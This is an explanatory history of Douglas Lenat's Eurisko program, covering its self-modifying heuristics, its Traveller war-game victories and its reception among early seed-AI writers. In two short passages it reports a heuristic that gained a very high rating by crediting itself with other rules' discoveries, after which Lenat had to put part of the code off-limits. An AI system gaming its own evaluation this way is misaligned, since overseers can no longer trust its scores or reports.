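# Eurisko as precedent and warning for self-improving AI

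## What Eurisko was and who read about it

Eurisko is a computer program that the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote between 1976 and the early 1980s, first at Carnegie Mellon University and then at Stanford. The name is Greek for "I discover". Lenat built the program to look for new ideas in any field he described to it. He stored the rules that guided its search in the same form as the ideas, so the program could also write new rules, change old ones and drop those that did badly. About fifteen years after Lenat published his results, a small group of people who hoped to build self-improving AI began to treat Eurisko as evidence about how such an AI would behave.

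The rules are heuristics, which are if-then rules of thumb for suggesting, pruning or judging steps in a search. One from Lenat's own work is "If a concept has few examples, try a more general version of it." A heuristic improves the odds of success but doesn't guarantee it, unlike the procedure for long division, which always gives the right answer. A program needs heuristics when there are too many possibilities to try one by one.

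### AM and its fixed heuristics

Lenat came to the subject after an earlier program disappointed him, according to the journalist George Johnson's profile *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), which is based partly on interviews with him. As a doctoral student at Stanford, Lenat wrote Beings, a program in which about a hundred subroutines imitated a group of experts writing software together. They reproduced a well-known program that learned to recognise arches made of blocks, but they could do nothing else, because Lenat had given each "expert" only the few facts that this job required. He decided that having a known target had made success too easy, so he chose mathematical research, where a program could start without one.

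The result was AM, the Automated Mathematician, which Stanford accepted as his dissertation in 1976. Lenat supplied it with 115 concepts from set theory, such as equality, union and intersection, and with 243 heuristics for exploring them. AM modified and combined the concepts, looked for examples of the new ones, and kept those that scored well by standards Lenat had written into it. It got from sets to the natural numbers. Union, the merging of two sets, led to addition, and addition led to multiplication. One heuristic was to consider the inverse of any interesting function, and applying it to multiplication gave AM the idea of a divisor. Another was to look at extreme cases, which led AM to numbers with only two divisors, the primes. AM then proposed, but did not prove, versions of Goldbach's conjecture (every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes) and of the theorem that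 every number has a unique set of prime factors.

After about 200 discoveries, AM produced fewer useful concepts and began to define things like numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat tracked its hit rate, the share of new concepts that turned out to be useful, and Johnson reports that it fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat thought the heuristics, which he had written for sets, were poor guides to the arithmetic and number theory AM had moved on to. He tested this by adding some new heuristics by hand, but the hit rate rose only slightly. Lenat kept to his explanation, though this result is weak support for it.

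If Lenat was right, a program with fixed heuristics can go only as far as those heuristics still apply, and its author has to intervene each time it enters new territory. His solution was to treat heuristics as another kind of concept. A program that could experiment on sets and numbers could then experiment on its own rules, record how they performed, and develop better ones as it acquired more concepts.

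### From 1976 to 2023

The project began in the same year as the dissertation. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat recalls expecting that he could simply add "Heuristics" to AM's list of fields and let the program explore it like any other. For years, nearly all the resulting heuristics were useless, and many were worse than useless. Each heuristic at that time consisted mainly of two large blocks of code in the programming language Lisp, and random changes to a large block of code usually break it.

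Lenat did not begin to consider changing the way the program stored its rules until 1979. With Russell Greiner and Greg Harris he built RLL, the Representation Language Language, and wrote Eurisko in it. RLL stores each concept in a data structure that Lenat called a unit, with a slot for each named property of the concept. A heuristic is also a unit, with its conditions and actions spread over many small slots. One slot, Worth, holds a number from 0 to 1000 that rates how useful the concept or heuristic is. With heuristics stored this way, changes to them made sense far more often, and useful new heuristics began to appear.

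In July 1981, a fleet of imaginary spaceships that Lenat had designed with Eurisko won a national war-game tournament, and a second fleet won in 1982. Lenat published the main technical account in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1983. Its abstract lists eight task domains: fleets for a naval war game, the elementary mathematics of sets and numbers, programming in Lisp, the evolution of animals, games as a general class, three-dimensional microchips, heuristics for discovering heuristics, and new types of slot. Lenat later adds a ninth, oil spills, which depended more on RLL than on Eurisko. He judged that the program had found both valuable concepts and useful new heuristics in only two of these domains, the war game and the microchips.

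In 1984 Lenat left this line of work and moved to a research consortium in Austin, Texas, to start Cyc, an attempt to write down by hand the common-sense knowledge that he had come to think programs like Eurisko lacked. He worked on Cyc for the rest of his career, from 1994 at his own company, Cycorp. He never released Eurisko's source code, which was found in a public archive only after he died on 31 August 2023.

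### The readers of 1998 to 2002

The people who became interested in Eurisko around 2000 mostly wrote to one another on two email lists. The Extropians list was for transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits. SL4, a newer and narrower list, was for people who already took the prospect of superhuman intelligence seriously and wanted to discuss how to create it. Many people on both lists expected a "Singularity", meaning the creation of minds more capable than human ones and the rapid change that would follow.

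Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, did most to bring Eurisko into these discussions. In September 1998 he posted to the Extropians a notice of a long, half-finished design document. *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI* (Yudkowsky, 1998) lists "The Art of Seed AIs" among the document's alternative titles. A note in his essay *The Plan to Singularity* dates the creation of his organisation, the Singularity Institute, to July 2000 and describes a new plan, in which a private research team would design the AI in three stages. In June 2001 the institute, since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length study of how to give such a system benevolent goals. These readers had a practical interest in Eurisko because they meant to build something like it.

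They called it "seed AI", a term Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: AI*, says he invented. He defines a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of the available hardware or can invent a fast way of making more.

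The definition does not specify how much people may help. *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a message to SL4, describes three stages. The system first tries to reach general intelligence through "unintelligent self-modification", then uses general intelligence to modify itself, and finally has its skills raised to human level and beyond. Programmers work on the AI throughout the early stages and act more like teachers in the last. Yudkowsky uses a separate term, "hard takeoff", for improvement that needs no significant human input and does not stop until the system is well beyond human intelligence. The wiki of LessWrong, a discussion forum that Yudkowsky founded in 2009, has since narrowed the definition of seed AI to a general intelligence that rewrites itself without human intervention. Eurisko does not meet that definition, since Lenat worked on it almost daily. The term was looser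 in 2001, and Yudkowsky assumed that a process like Eurisko's, in which heuristics improve heuristics, would run in the background while the programmers built everything else.

Recursive self-improvement is improvement in which each gain also increases the system's ability to make further gains. The Extropians argued about whether history contained any examples. The economist Robin Hanson pointed to human culture, which changes what it teaches the young and so changes itself. In reply, Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, distinguished the thing being improved from the thing improving it. Evolution improved human brains, but the better brains did not make evolution better at design. In a seed AI the two are the same, which Yudkowsky expressed as "C" "being optimized by 'C'".

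He put the difference as an equation. Let *y* be the level of intelligence and *y′* the rate at which it grows. In every earlier case the rate depended on some outside process, *y′* = *P*(evolution) or *y′* = *P*(technology). For a seed AI it depends on the level already reached:

*y′* = *P*(*y*)

If *P* rises in proportion to *y*, growth is exponential, and if *P* rises faster than that, growth is faster than exponential. But *P* may also shrink as the easy improvements run out. The curve then flattens into a plateau, where a self-modifying program stops producing useful improvements. The equation alone does not determine which of these happens. Yudkowsky did not claim that it did, and he offered to bet everything he owned that a real AI would not follow the equation. He used it to show what was wrong with analogies from history.

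Four years later, he returned to the distinction in Yudkowsky (2002), *Re: Seed AI milestones*. He called evolution and culture "weakly" self-improving because the improvements came from an outside process that was already powerful and did not itself grow stronger in the period he considered. A mind that enhances itself recursively is "strongly" self-improving. He concluded that one cannot assume such a mind's growth will be at least exponential early on, or at most exponential later. Predicting its growth would therefore take evidence, and Eurisko was one of very few programs that could provide any.

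### What they could consult

Most of these readers learned about Eurisko secondhand. One likely route was *Engines of Creation*, Eric Drexler's popular 1986 book on nanotechnology, which describes Eurisko and its rules of thumb in a chapter on thinking machines. In March 2001 a member of the Extropians list who signed as Jim F. remarked that anyone who had read Yudkowsky's essays knew how important he considered the program, and guessed that Yudkowsky had learned of it from Drexler. The novelist Damien Broderick was less sure, and pointed out in *Re: Eurisko and Paranoia TV* (2001) that Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* already refers to Lenat's early work, though not by the name Eurisko.

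Yudkowsky had been looking for something better than the secondhand accounts since he was about fourteen. In December 1999 he announced that he finally had a copy of Lenat's 1982 article, "The Nature of Heuristics". Yudkowsky (1999), in *EURISKO article obtained*, explains that until then he had wondered whether the program's architecture contained any fundamental ideas that the secondhand accounts had missed. His exchange with Hanson, in which he ranks Eurisko among the big insights of AI, took place fifteen months before he first saw the article. He did not mention having the 1983 paper, the third in the same series, which contains the fullest description of the program and its results.

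Anyone with access to a university library could have read both, along with a 1984 paper in which Lenat and John Seely Brown reconsidered why the two programs had worked. Johnson's profile, also from 1984, was the most readable account. The 1983 paper includes complete units and explains in prose how Eurisko chose its topics, tasks and rules, so the LessWrong wiki's entry on Eurisko is wrong that no technical specifications came out before Lenat's death.

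It does not print the program. Lenat turned down requests for the source code, according to *Let's reimplement EURISKO!*, a later post on the same forum. In 1999 Yudkowsky knew where to find a printout but had not had the chance to see it. So nobody in this circle could run Eurisko or check how much of a given result came from the program and how much from Lenat. Apart from the tournaments, which other players witnessed, nearly everything they knew about the program's performance came from Lenat.

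On this evidence, a reader could interpret Eurisko in four ways. It could be a precedent, a working program that had improved its own methods. Yudkowsky took this view when he called it "the current record holder in seed AI" and said it had held the record since 1982. It could be a warning, because one of the heuristics it created earned a very high Worth by crediting itself with discoveries that other rules had made. Hanson saw evidence of a ceiling, because Lenat himself had concluded from Eurisko that further progress depended on collecting a great many small pieces of knowledge, and had set out to collect them. Or the achievement could be mostly Lenat's own work, since he read the program's output each morning, removed the heuristics he thought bad and rewarded the ones he liked.

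## How Eurisko's heuristics changed other heuristics

The choice between these interpretations depends on what Eurisko could change about itself and how well those changes turned out. Lenat explains the mechanism in his 1983 paper on the program. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983), a companion paper in the same journal volume, gives worked examples, including several in which one heuristic produced another.

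### Units and slots

The unit for set union, for example, has a Worth of 650 and an IsA slot that lists the classes set union belongs to, such as operations that take two inputs. Rules treat each slot as a function, so a rule that evaluates Worth(SetUnion) gets 650 whether the program stored that number or calculates it on request. Lenat or the program could therefore change how Eurisko stored something without rewriting the rules that used it.

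Some slots in a heuristic's unit hold conditions. IfPotentiallyRelevant is a quick test that screens out most situations, and IfTrulyRelevant is a slower, fuller test. Other slots hold actions, such as ThenDefineNewConcepts, which creates units, and ThenConjecture, which proposes a regularity. Eurisko doesn't run some slots, but other rules can read them, including those for the heuristic's Worth, origin and average running time. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat (1982) counted more than a hundred properties of heuristics that had proved useful to the program.

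Many units have two ratings. Worth applies to the thing the unit represents, while MyWorth applies to the unit as a part of Eurisko. MyWorth depends on how much processor time the unit has wasted, how many interesting analogies it has led to, and how many changes to it have been fruitful. The unit for the energy gun, a weapon in the war game, began with 500 for both. Its Worth fell to 100 after dozens of simulated battles in which ships with enough armour were immune to energy guns. Its MyWorth fell only to 400, after Eurisko spent some time looking for analogies between the energy gun and other weapons and found little. The distinction matters less for heuristics because they are useful only inside the program, and Lenat usually gives only their Worth.

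Each kind of slot also has its own unit. The IsA unit, which Lenat created in April 1979, records that any concept may have an IsA slot, that its inverse is the Examples slot, and that its Worth is 600. When a rule adds set union to the examples of some class, Eurisko uses the inverse to add that class to set union's IsA slot. Because these descriptions are ordinary units, the rules can examine and add to the program's vocabulary.

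### From topic to task to rule

Eurisko runs three nested loops. Each loop selects something, works on it and reviews the result. The outer loop selects a topic, the middle loop selects a task within that topic, and the inner loop selects a heuristic that might help with the task.

At first, eight of Eurisko's concepts served as topics, among them games, number theory and the physics of electronic devices. Each topic had an agenda, a list of rated tasks. To place a new task, Eurisko followed the links from the task's subject up to more general concepts until it reached a topic. A task about palindromes would go on the agendas of both number theory and aesthetics. The program then worked on one topic for minutes or longer, though rarely for days, of processor time. Lenat wanted it to persist because research often stagnates between bursts of discovery, and a program that moved on at the first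 lull would make only superficial discoveries.

A typical Eurisko task is to find some examples of prime palindromes. Each task on the agenda is stored with the reasons for doing it, and Eurisko re-examines the top task's reasons before starting. If they have become stale and the task's rating drops below the second task's, Eurisko puts it back on the agenda and repeats the check with the new top task. It doesn't need to re-examine the whole agenda, because ratings almost never go up at this stage.

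Once it has a task, Eurisko collects the heuristics attached to the relevant concept and its generalisations. It then tests their If slots and carries out the Then slots of those that apply. Eurisko uses other rules to decide the order. When time is short, it checks early whether there is time to run a heuristic, and when there are many candidates, it may run one quick test on all of them before examining any in detail. Other things being equal, it runs specific heuristics before general ones and those with higher Worth before those with lower Worth.

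In the review, which Lenat calls a post-mortem, Eurisko records how many rules succeeded and how much time and memory they used, and reassesses whether the task is worth doing again. A failed task usually returns to the agenda along with new tasks that might make it possible. If those succeed, the original task's priority rises. If no heuristic can explain the failure, only the original task returns to the agenda.

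In 2023, a programmer with the pseudonym White_Flame found files in SAILDART, an archive of old Stanford computer files, that included a Eurisko log from 20 March 1981 (White_Flame, *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*). In the log, Eurisko begins with a task, rated 825, to find examples of perfect squares (Lenat, 1981, *Starting EURISKO*). It can't do this without some results of squaring numbers, so a heuristic named H10 creates a task, rated 824, to get them. That task produces 200 results. The original task then resumes with its rating cut to 412 and finds 200 perfect squares. Each entry also names the heuristic credited with proposing the task.

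### Why there were no separate meta-rules

Eurisko's heuristics operate on units, and heuristics are themselves units, so the same heuristic can work on a number, a circuit or another heuristic. Eurisko therefore didn't need a distinct class of meta-rules (rules about rules) with their own format and a separate part of the program to run them. One of Lenat's examples is a rule for operations that are sometimes useful but always use a lot of resources, which recommends trying narrower versions of them. The rule fitted its own description, so Eurisko used it to create narrower versions of the rule itself, and Lenat reports that some of these were more efficient and more useful.

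He describes in more detail a second case, a heuristic labelled R26. It looks for a concept with two slots of the same type, where the contents of one are unexpectedly more interesting than those of the other. It then defines a similar concept with the interesting contents moved across. R26 generated so many possibilities that it took a lot of time. When Eurisko applied R26 to itself, the unexpectedly interesting slot was the one that checks whether there is enough time to run. The new version included that check in its quick test of relevance, so it ran only when there was plenty of processor time. Its Worth rose while the original's fell, and Eurisko eventually archived the original.

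Heuristics could also produce entirely new rules. R22 looks for two slots of a concept that can hold the same type of value and writes a heuristic about the case where the two values are equal. For the two inputs of a function, this gave a rule to study what happens when both inputs are the same. That rule leads from addition to doubling and from multiplication to squaring. For a function's input and output, R22 gave a rule to look for values that the function leaves unchanged. Both are good heuristics, but the first was a rediscovery. AM had used it to explore set theory, and Lenat already knew it was valuable.

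Eurisko eventually defined a class of rules that could operate on other rules, a distinction Lenat had left out. It kept the class because these rules took much longer to run on heuristics than on ordinary concepts. Lenat calls this unfortunate for his philosophy but thinks the explanation is clear in hindsight. Testing a new heuristic means using it, and each use may require the program to create and test a dozen concepts. He estimates that testing a heuristic takes about ten times as much effort as testing a concept. Eurisko therefore learned about heuristics much more slowly than about concepts, even though it used the same mechanism for both.

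Lenat reports that after Eurisko's development, people had written 25 heuristics about heuristics by hand, and that the program had produced over 300. He doesn't specify how many of the program's heuristics were any good.

The log suggests that many such products were trivial. Heuristic H1 recommends specialising an action that is sometimes useful. In the March 1981 run it applied to itself, since the program had a few valuable examples of H1's results and a great many poor ones. Eurisko set up a task to specialise H1 and chose which slots to change at random. It made five variants:

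- One had words missing from the short English description of the rule.
- One printed its messages at a different level of detail, 9 instead of 13.
- Two had one name swapped for another inside their action slots.
- One had a narrower condition for when the rule might apply.

Only the last of these changed when H1 would be relevant. Later in the same run, H1 and its variants proposed further specialisations of H1, and Eurisko made copies that differed from H1 only in their Worth, which fell from 705 to 291 in one and from 707 to 127 in another. These examples come from a single run, about three and a half months before the first tournament. But Lenat also found that a surprising fraction of attempts to generalise heuristics gave results not perceptibly different from the originals. His rule to check for this proved even more useful for heuristics than for ordinary concepts.

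### The failed generalisation of H12

Lenat's fullest account of Eurisko learning about heuristics begins with one he identifies only as H12, which had worked many times. Another heuristic was to try generalising any operator with a good record. Since heuristics count as operators, it added a task to an agenda to find more general versions of H12.

When Eurisko reached the task, several heuristics provided ways to do it. One detected that H12's quick test, its IfPotentiallyRelevant slot, consisted of conditions joined by AND, so all of them had to be true for H12 to pass. The heuristic replaced AND with OR, so any one would be enough, and saved the result as a new unit, H12′.

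H12′ passed its quick test much more often than H12 had, so Eurisko had to run the slower, fuller test on more cases. That test rejected all the additional cases, so H12′ was relevant no more often than H12. The new quick test was also not noticeably faster than the old one.

Eurisko detected the failure and eliminated H12′. It then wrote several heuristics, each of which would have stopped it from keeping H12′ if it had existed earlier:

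- Never replace AND with OR in an If slot of a heuristic.
- Never generalise the IfPotentiallyRelevant slot of a heuristic.
- Never change the main connective in a slot.

One failure can't establish any of these rules, and the third would also rule out changes that might be useful elsewhere. Eurisko allowed for this by giving each new heuristic only some chance of being followed and keeping detailed records of how each one performed. The first rule and a variant of the second eventually became permanent.

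In the log, Lenat at one point stops the program and opens a heuristic summarised as "Kill a concept that leads to lots of garbage". It looks for a unit that has been used repeatedly to create others, none of which has proved useful. If that unit's Worth has fallen to 175 or less, the code applies every member of a class named HindSightRule to it before deleting it, which let Eurisko examine a bad unit for lessons first.

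H12 is a case of Eurisko improving how it improved itself. The two permanent heuristics would affect how Eurisko changed its heuristics from then on, which is the kind of loop Yudkowsky's equation describes. The gain was limited because both rules forbid a type of change, so they could save time on bad candidates but could not suggest better ones. Lenat doesn't report how much time they saved or whether they made later changes to heuristics succeed more often.

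### Changes to Eurisko's own Lisp code

Lenat also gave the program units for 200 common functions of Interlisp, the version of Lisp he used, and for about half of Eurisko's own functions, so it could study and change its own code as it did mathematical concepts. His main example involves two functions for comparing data. EQ tests whether two expressions refer to the same object in the computer's memory. EQUAL tests whether they have the same structure and contents, even if they are separate copies. Any two expressions that pass EQ should therefore pass EQUAL, but two that pass EQUAL may fail EQ.

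Lenat had recorded no connection between the Lisp functions EQ and EQUAL. Eurisko collected examples of each and conjectured, correctly, that EQ was a special case of EQUAL. A heuristic then suggested speeding up EQUAL by trying EQ first. This helped more than it should have, because a bug in Interlisp-D made EQUAL far too slow when its two inputs were identical. The bug was quickly fixed once it was discovered.

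The program next went through its own code, replacing EQUAL with EQ in some places, which makes a test stricter, and EQ with EQUAL in others, which makes it looser. Lenat had been fairly careful in choosing between them, so most of the stricter tests were errors and most of the looser ones were useless. A few changes did improve the program. Eurisko also had a very general heuristic for replacing a function with one that needed less computation and could often do the same job. The program used this heuristic to derive a more specific rule, to use EQ instead of EQUAL where possible, which Lisp programmers would recognise as sound advice.

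Other results caused problems. Eurisko defined the set of structures that could be equal without being the same object, then defined the set of everything else. This second set turned out to be Lisp's atoms, the indivisible items from which lists are built. With this concept, the program could overwrite part of an atom's internal record, which destroyed its working environment. Lenat found this hard to prevent. Eurisko also tried replacing APPEND with NCONC, which joins lists faster but less safely because it alters the originals. After these experiences, it defined a class of fast but dangerous functions.

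Eurisko also learned from errors it made when generalising tests by removing one of several conditions joined by AND, which often broke the code. In Lisp, AND can join independent conditions, but it can also let one condition protect the next. For instance, a program might check that a number isn't zero before dividing by it, and removing the check lets the program divide by zero. Eurisko produced a heuristic for distinguishing these two uses and removing conditions only when they were independent.

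Lenat compares large programs to organisms, because a random change to either is much more likely to do damage than to produce a useful mutant. Eurisko's successes in programming all came from functions that he had written as units, in which each piece of code was short and had a known purpose. He came to think this match between representation and operators was essential.

### The yield of the mathematics run

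In mathematics, Eurisko began with about 200 concepts from set theory and number theory, and with 50 heuristics. Lenat had condensed these heuristics from AM's 243 with the computer scientists Woody Bledsoe and Herbert Simon, and they covered most of what the originals had done. In about 500 hours of running, the program evaluated another thousand concepts and rated 200 of them as interesting. People who later inspected those 200 agreed. They included 11 valuable new heuristics and 7 useful new types of slot.

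| Result | Number | Share of concepts considered | Running time per result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interesting concepts of all kinds | 200 | 20% | 2.5 hours |
| Valuable new heuristics | 11 | 1.1% | 45 hours |
| Useful new types of slot | 7 | 0.7% | 71 hours |

Heuristics made up 5.5% of the interesting results and slots 3.5%. Lenat doesn't separate failed heuristics from other rejected concepts, so these figures don't show how often changes to heuristics succeeded. He estimates that about half of the program's time went into useful mathematical results, a quarter into awful concepts, and a quarter into attempts to create heuristics and slots. If those proportions hold for the whole run, Eurisko spent about 125 hours on these attempts and succeeded 18 times, or about once every seven hours. That is better than the table implies, but still slow compared with the production of ordinary concepts.

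One of the new heuristics came from Eurisko's work on multiplication. Multiplying numbers was quick, but the inverse, finding every way to factor a number, took much longer. Eurisko had lost more time on this than it would have spent searching for a faster method. It generalised the experience into a rule to look for a fast way to compute any inverse function it was going to use even once. Lenat comments that the program would have run better if it had had this rule from the beginning.

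That claim is testable, and it is the most relevant one for self-improvement. One could test it by running the same mathematics again with the 11 heuristics in place from the start and seeing whether the program found useful concepts faster. Lenat doesn't report this comparison. He admits that none of the 11 was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. He suggests that centuries of mathematicians may have left little to find by simple methods, or that he had organised the program's mathematical knowledge too rigidly.

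### What Eurisko could change

Lenat wrote Eurisko so that it could change itself at four levels, and it had less success the closer the changes came to its own control system.

Eurisko routinely changed its domain concepts, which were the sets, numbers, ships and circuits it worked on. AM could already do this with mathematical concepts.

Eurisko's new ability was to change heuristics. Lenat believed that it had to do this rarely, because each new heuristic may generate many concepts and further heuristics, and their number can grow very quickly. The program needed other heuristics to limit this growth.

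At the third level, Eurisko changed its vocabulary by creating new kinds of slot, which gave it new terms for describing concepts and rules. In its work on microchips, the Parts slot came to hold dozens or even hundreds of entries for a single device. Eurisko used one heuristic to propose splitting any slot with more than about three times the average number of entries, and another to propose grouping the entries by form. It then replaced Parts with separate slots for gates, doped regions, channels and wires. In the mathematics run, four of the seven new slots were for heuristics only. Three of these made it easier to state recurring conditions, such as a new function always returning the same value or turning out to be identical to the function it came from. Lenat puts the overall average at one new kind of slot for every seven new heuristics, although the mathematics run produced nearly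 two for every three. He considered creating new kinds of slot one of the program's most important activities in the long term.

The fourth level was the control code, which ran the loops that chose topics, tasks and rules. Lenat represented the basic loop as a unit and the three nested loops as specialisations of it, so that the program could try to improve them. He reports that its attempts had "always resulted in bugs", which he blames on an inadequate grasp of programming and of models of learning, among other things.

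Representing the loops this way also let Eurisko explain what it was doing, detect some infinite loops, and find rules whose quick test took longer than their full one. This last problem came up many times in heuristics written by other heuristics. Rules could also influence control without rewriting the loops, for example by splitting an overgrown agenda or assembling a different procedure for running the heuristics on a particular task. But Lenat later had to make a small part of the code off-limits to the rest of the program, after a heuristic began taking credit for other rules' discoveries.

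By 1983 Eurisko had improved some of its heuristics, its vocabulary and a few of its Lisp functions. But according to Lenat, it had never successfully changed the loops that ran them, so it was far from being a seed AI in Yudkowsky's sense.

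## The Traveller tournament victories

Lenat tested Eurisko more directly in a war game than in mathematics, where he never measured whether its new heuristics made it better. In the game, strangers tried to beat the fleets he had designed with the program.

Traveller is a science-fiction game published by Game Designers' Workshop. In its Trillion Credit Squadron tournaments (Traveller TCS), each player spent an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships, and the fleets then fought in pairs. Lenat entered twice, at the Origins games convention in San Mateo, California, over the 4 July weekend of 1981, and in Baltimore a year later. Each tournament was a six-round knockout, enough for 64 players. Lenat reports that nobody connected with Eurisko had played the game or seen anyone play it before the first tournament.

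### The size of the design problem

To design a ship, a player chose its armour, engines, fuel, weapons, computer and backup systems. These choices affected one another, since armour added weight and a more powerful engine might need more fuel. The player then decided how many ships of each design to build. The fleet also had to obey rules, such as a requirement that ships holding at least 10% of the fleet's fuel be able to collect and process more.

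Lenat counted about 50 parameters per ship, with about ten values for each, and up to 100 different ships in a fleet. That gives 10⁵⁰ possible designs for a single ship. For 100 different ships there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁴⁸⁴² if their order doesn't matter. Players usually built many ships to the same design, and Lenat's 1981 fleet used only six designs. Six designs still allow about 10³⁰⁰ combinations, though many would break the rules.

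Lenat concluded that neither a systematic search nor random sampling was likely to succeed. He was right about those two methods, but the problem may have been easier than it looks from the numbers. A program that adjusted one parameter at a time could try every value of all 50 in about 500 trials. This simpler method might miss designs that work only when several parameters change together, but Lenat doesn't report trying it.

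Most players designed fleets of about 20 large ships, each with one enormous gun. The game's designers had arrived at the same design using linear programming, a mathematical method for finding the best mix under fixed constraints. Lenat gave Eurisko a similar fleet as its starting point.

### From simulated battles to design rules

Lenat described the game to Eurisko in 146 units, each about half a page long, which he entered by hand. Most covered weapons, defences, types of damage and the rules for fleets. He also added three heuristics for managing simulations by checking whether a battle was over, trying to predict the winner, and checking for battles that would go on forever.

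Eurisko began playing the game in the same way that it looked for perfect squares. The unit for playing a fleet battle had no examples, so a general heuristic created a task to find some. To produce an example, the program had to design two fleets and simulate a battle between them. It then learned from the result in four steps:

1. It identified the differences between the two fleets, which were often in the design of individual ships.
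2. It wrote several candidate rules, each of which would have been enough to prefer the winning design.
3. It checked these rules against its records of earlier battles.
4. If more than one rule survived, it designed new fleets that each followed one of the rules and violated the others, and simulated more battles.

The last step was a controlled experiment. If a winning fleet had both thicker armour and more ships, for instance, a single battle couldn't show which had mattered, but a battle between a fleet with only the armour and one with only the extra ships might. Sometimes the results were circular, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. Eurisko then kept all the candidates at a somewhat lower Worth and tried a very different fleet.

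At first, Eurisko changed its fleets at random. It soon found that more ships, smaller ships and thicker armour all helped, and it used these rules to limit the changes it tried next. Some rules were useful even though Eurisko had misread the evidence for them. For example, the energy gun did poorly because of armour, but Eurisko attributed this to the gun's inability to hit anything at long range. It concluded that a weapon that is useless at one range is probably not worth buying in quantity, which Lenat considered a good heuristic anyway.

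In his 1982 article, Lenat put the computing time at roughly 500 hours. In his 1983 paper he gave a total of 1,300 hours, by which time Eurisko had also designed the second fleet. Johnson reports some 10,000 simulated battles before the first tournament, without giving a source. Lenat's battles took 2 to 30 minutes each, and 10,000 of them in 500 hours would average 3 minutes, so the figures are compatible if most battles were short. The work was also fairly quick, since Lenat created the energy gun's unit on 4 June 1981, a month before the tournament.

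### The 1981 fleet

Lenat refers readers to Wiseman's 1981 report in the *Journal of the Travellers' Aid Society*, the game's magazine, for a full list of the ships. Players have since circulated copies of the list. *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, a Traveller forum post by collins355, reproduces it, and another forum member identifies the magazine issue as number 10. Agility in the list measures how well a ship can dodge, and the highest value in this fleet is 6.

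| Class | Number | Size in tons | Agility | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | 75 | 11,100 | 2 | Armoured ship with many small missile batteries |
| Garter | 4 | 12,000 | 4 | Fuel tanker that also carries missiles |
| Cisor | 4 | 19,980 | 0 | Carrier of a large meson gun |
| Queller | 3 | 19,600 | 0 | Carrier of a large particle accelerator, for killing small ships |
| Wasp | 7 | 1,000 | 6 | Small ship that is very hard to hit |
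| Bee | 3 | 99 | 0 | Fighter |

The classes add up to the 96 ships that Lenat reports. *Note to Self* (2025), a wargamer's blog post about the tournament, points out that most of the hulls are hollowed-out asteroids, which were cheap to build. Even so, the listed prices come to about 1.23 trillion credits, well over the budget. These prices may leave out a discount for building many ships of the same design, since 20% off would bring the total to 0.98 trillion.

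One general rule Eurisko drew from its simulations was that the best choice in this game is almost always nearly, but not quite, extreme. For example, the main ships had an agility of 2, slightly above the minimum. They also had one of each type of small weapon except missiles, although the obvious choices were to have none or a great many. The single laser was there mainly to absorb damage, because of how the rules distributed hits among a ship's systems. Lenat's third example, that the fleet had 96 ships out of a possible 100, is harder to confirm because the entry requirements quoted on the forum limit a fleet to 200 pilots and don't mention a maximum number of ships.

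Eurisko found the small, agile ship by accident. In one simulation, a lifeboat was the only survivor of an otherwise poor fleet, and the other side fired at it round after round without hitting it. Eurisko made a rule of including such a ship, and a very general heuristic then led it to look for something that could destroy one. It arrived at a slow ship with the best available computer and a single huge accelerator. Players usually ignored the accelerator because it did little damage to heavily armoured ships, but it was very easy to aim.

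Lenat describes the lifeboat as a single, unarmoured ship, and Johnson calls it unarmed. The circulating list instead has seven Wasps, with the same armour rating as the main ships and a battery of missiles. It also includes four ships with big meson guns, although Lenat gives the impression that Eurisko had dropped big guns almost entirely. His description is accurate for the 75 main ships but simplifies the rest.

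### Why 96 ships beat 20

Lenat gives the numbers for what he calls the most common course of a battle in the tournament.

| Exchanges of fire completed | Eurisko's ships | Opponent's ships |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 20 |
| 1 | 81 | 15 |
| 2 | 70 | 11 |
| 4 | 46 | 1 |
| 5 | 46 | 0 |

In the first exchange, each of the opponent's ships sank 0.75 ships on average and each of Eurisko's sank 0.052, so the opponent's ships were 14.4 times as effective. This wasn't enough to offset Eurisko's larger fleet. Under Lanchester's square law, a simple model of combat, a fleet's fighting strength depends on the effectiveness of one ship multiplied by the *square* of the number of ships, because a larger fleet both fires more shots and loses a smaller fraction of its firepower with each ship sunk. Eurisko had 4.8 times as many ships, so the opponent's big ships needed to be 4.8², or about 23, times as effective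 to break even.

The model predicts that about 59 of Eurisko's ships would survive. Lenat's figure is 46, because Eurisko lost more ships in the third and fourth exchanges than the first two would suggest. Damage that built up over several rounds could explain the extra losses.

Johnson reports that Eurisko's first tournament battle followed this pattern. The second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing, and later opponents gave up in the first or second round of combat. Most of Eurisko's matches lasted a few minutes, compared with two to four hours for a typical match.

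The opponent in the final had the fleet most similar to Eurisko's, with slow, heavily armoured ships and few large weapons, but he had no fast ship and nothing designed to kill one. Lenat told him that if Eurisko's side began to lose, it would leave only its unhittable ship, the accidental lifeboat, in the front line, withdraw and repair the others, and start again, as often as necessary. The opponent checked the calculations and surrendered before the fleets exchanged fire.

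### The second fleet and the rules that carried over

The organisers changed the rules for 1982. They banned the repair of damaged ships, which made the unhittable ship almost useless, and they made large weapons much cheaper. They also slowed down a manoeuvre in which damaged warships traded places with fuel tankers in the rear.

Lenat traces his use of that manoeuvre to the rule about identical inputs, which turns addition into doubling. In fleet design, he writes, the rule "caused us to consider" using the same ships as both tankers and warships, so the idea may not have come from the program alone. The armed Garter tankers in the list fit his account. But he also claims that the rules required players to hold tankers back from battle, and the entry requirements quoted on the forum don't mention this.

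For 1982, Lenat and Eurisko produced a fleet whose main ships were very fast and had no armour. It still had no large weapons, despite the lower prices, and experienced players jeered at it as they had at the first. The fleet won, and the opponent in the final again resigned without firing.

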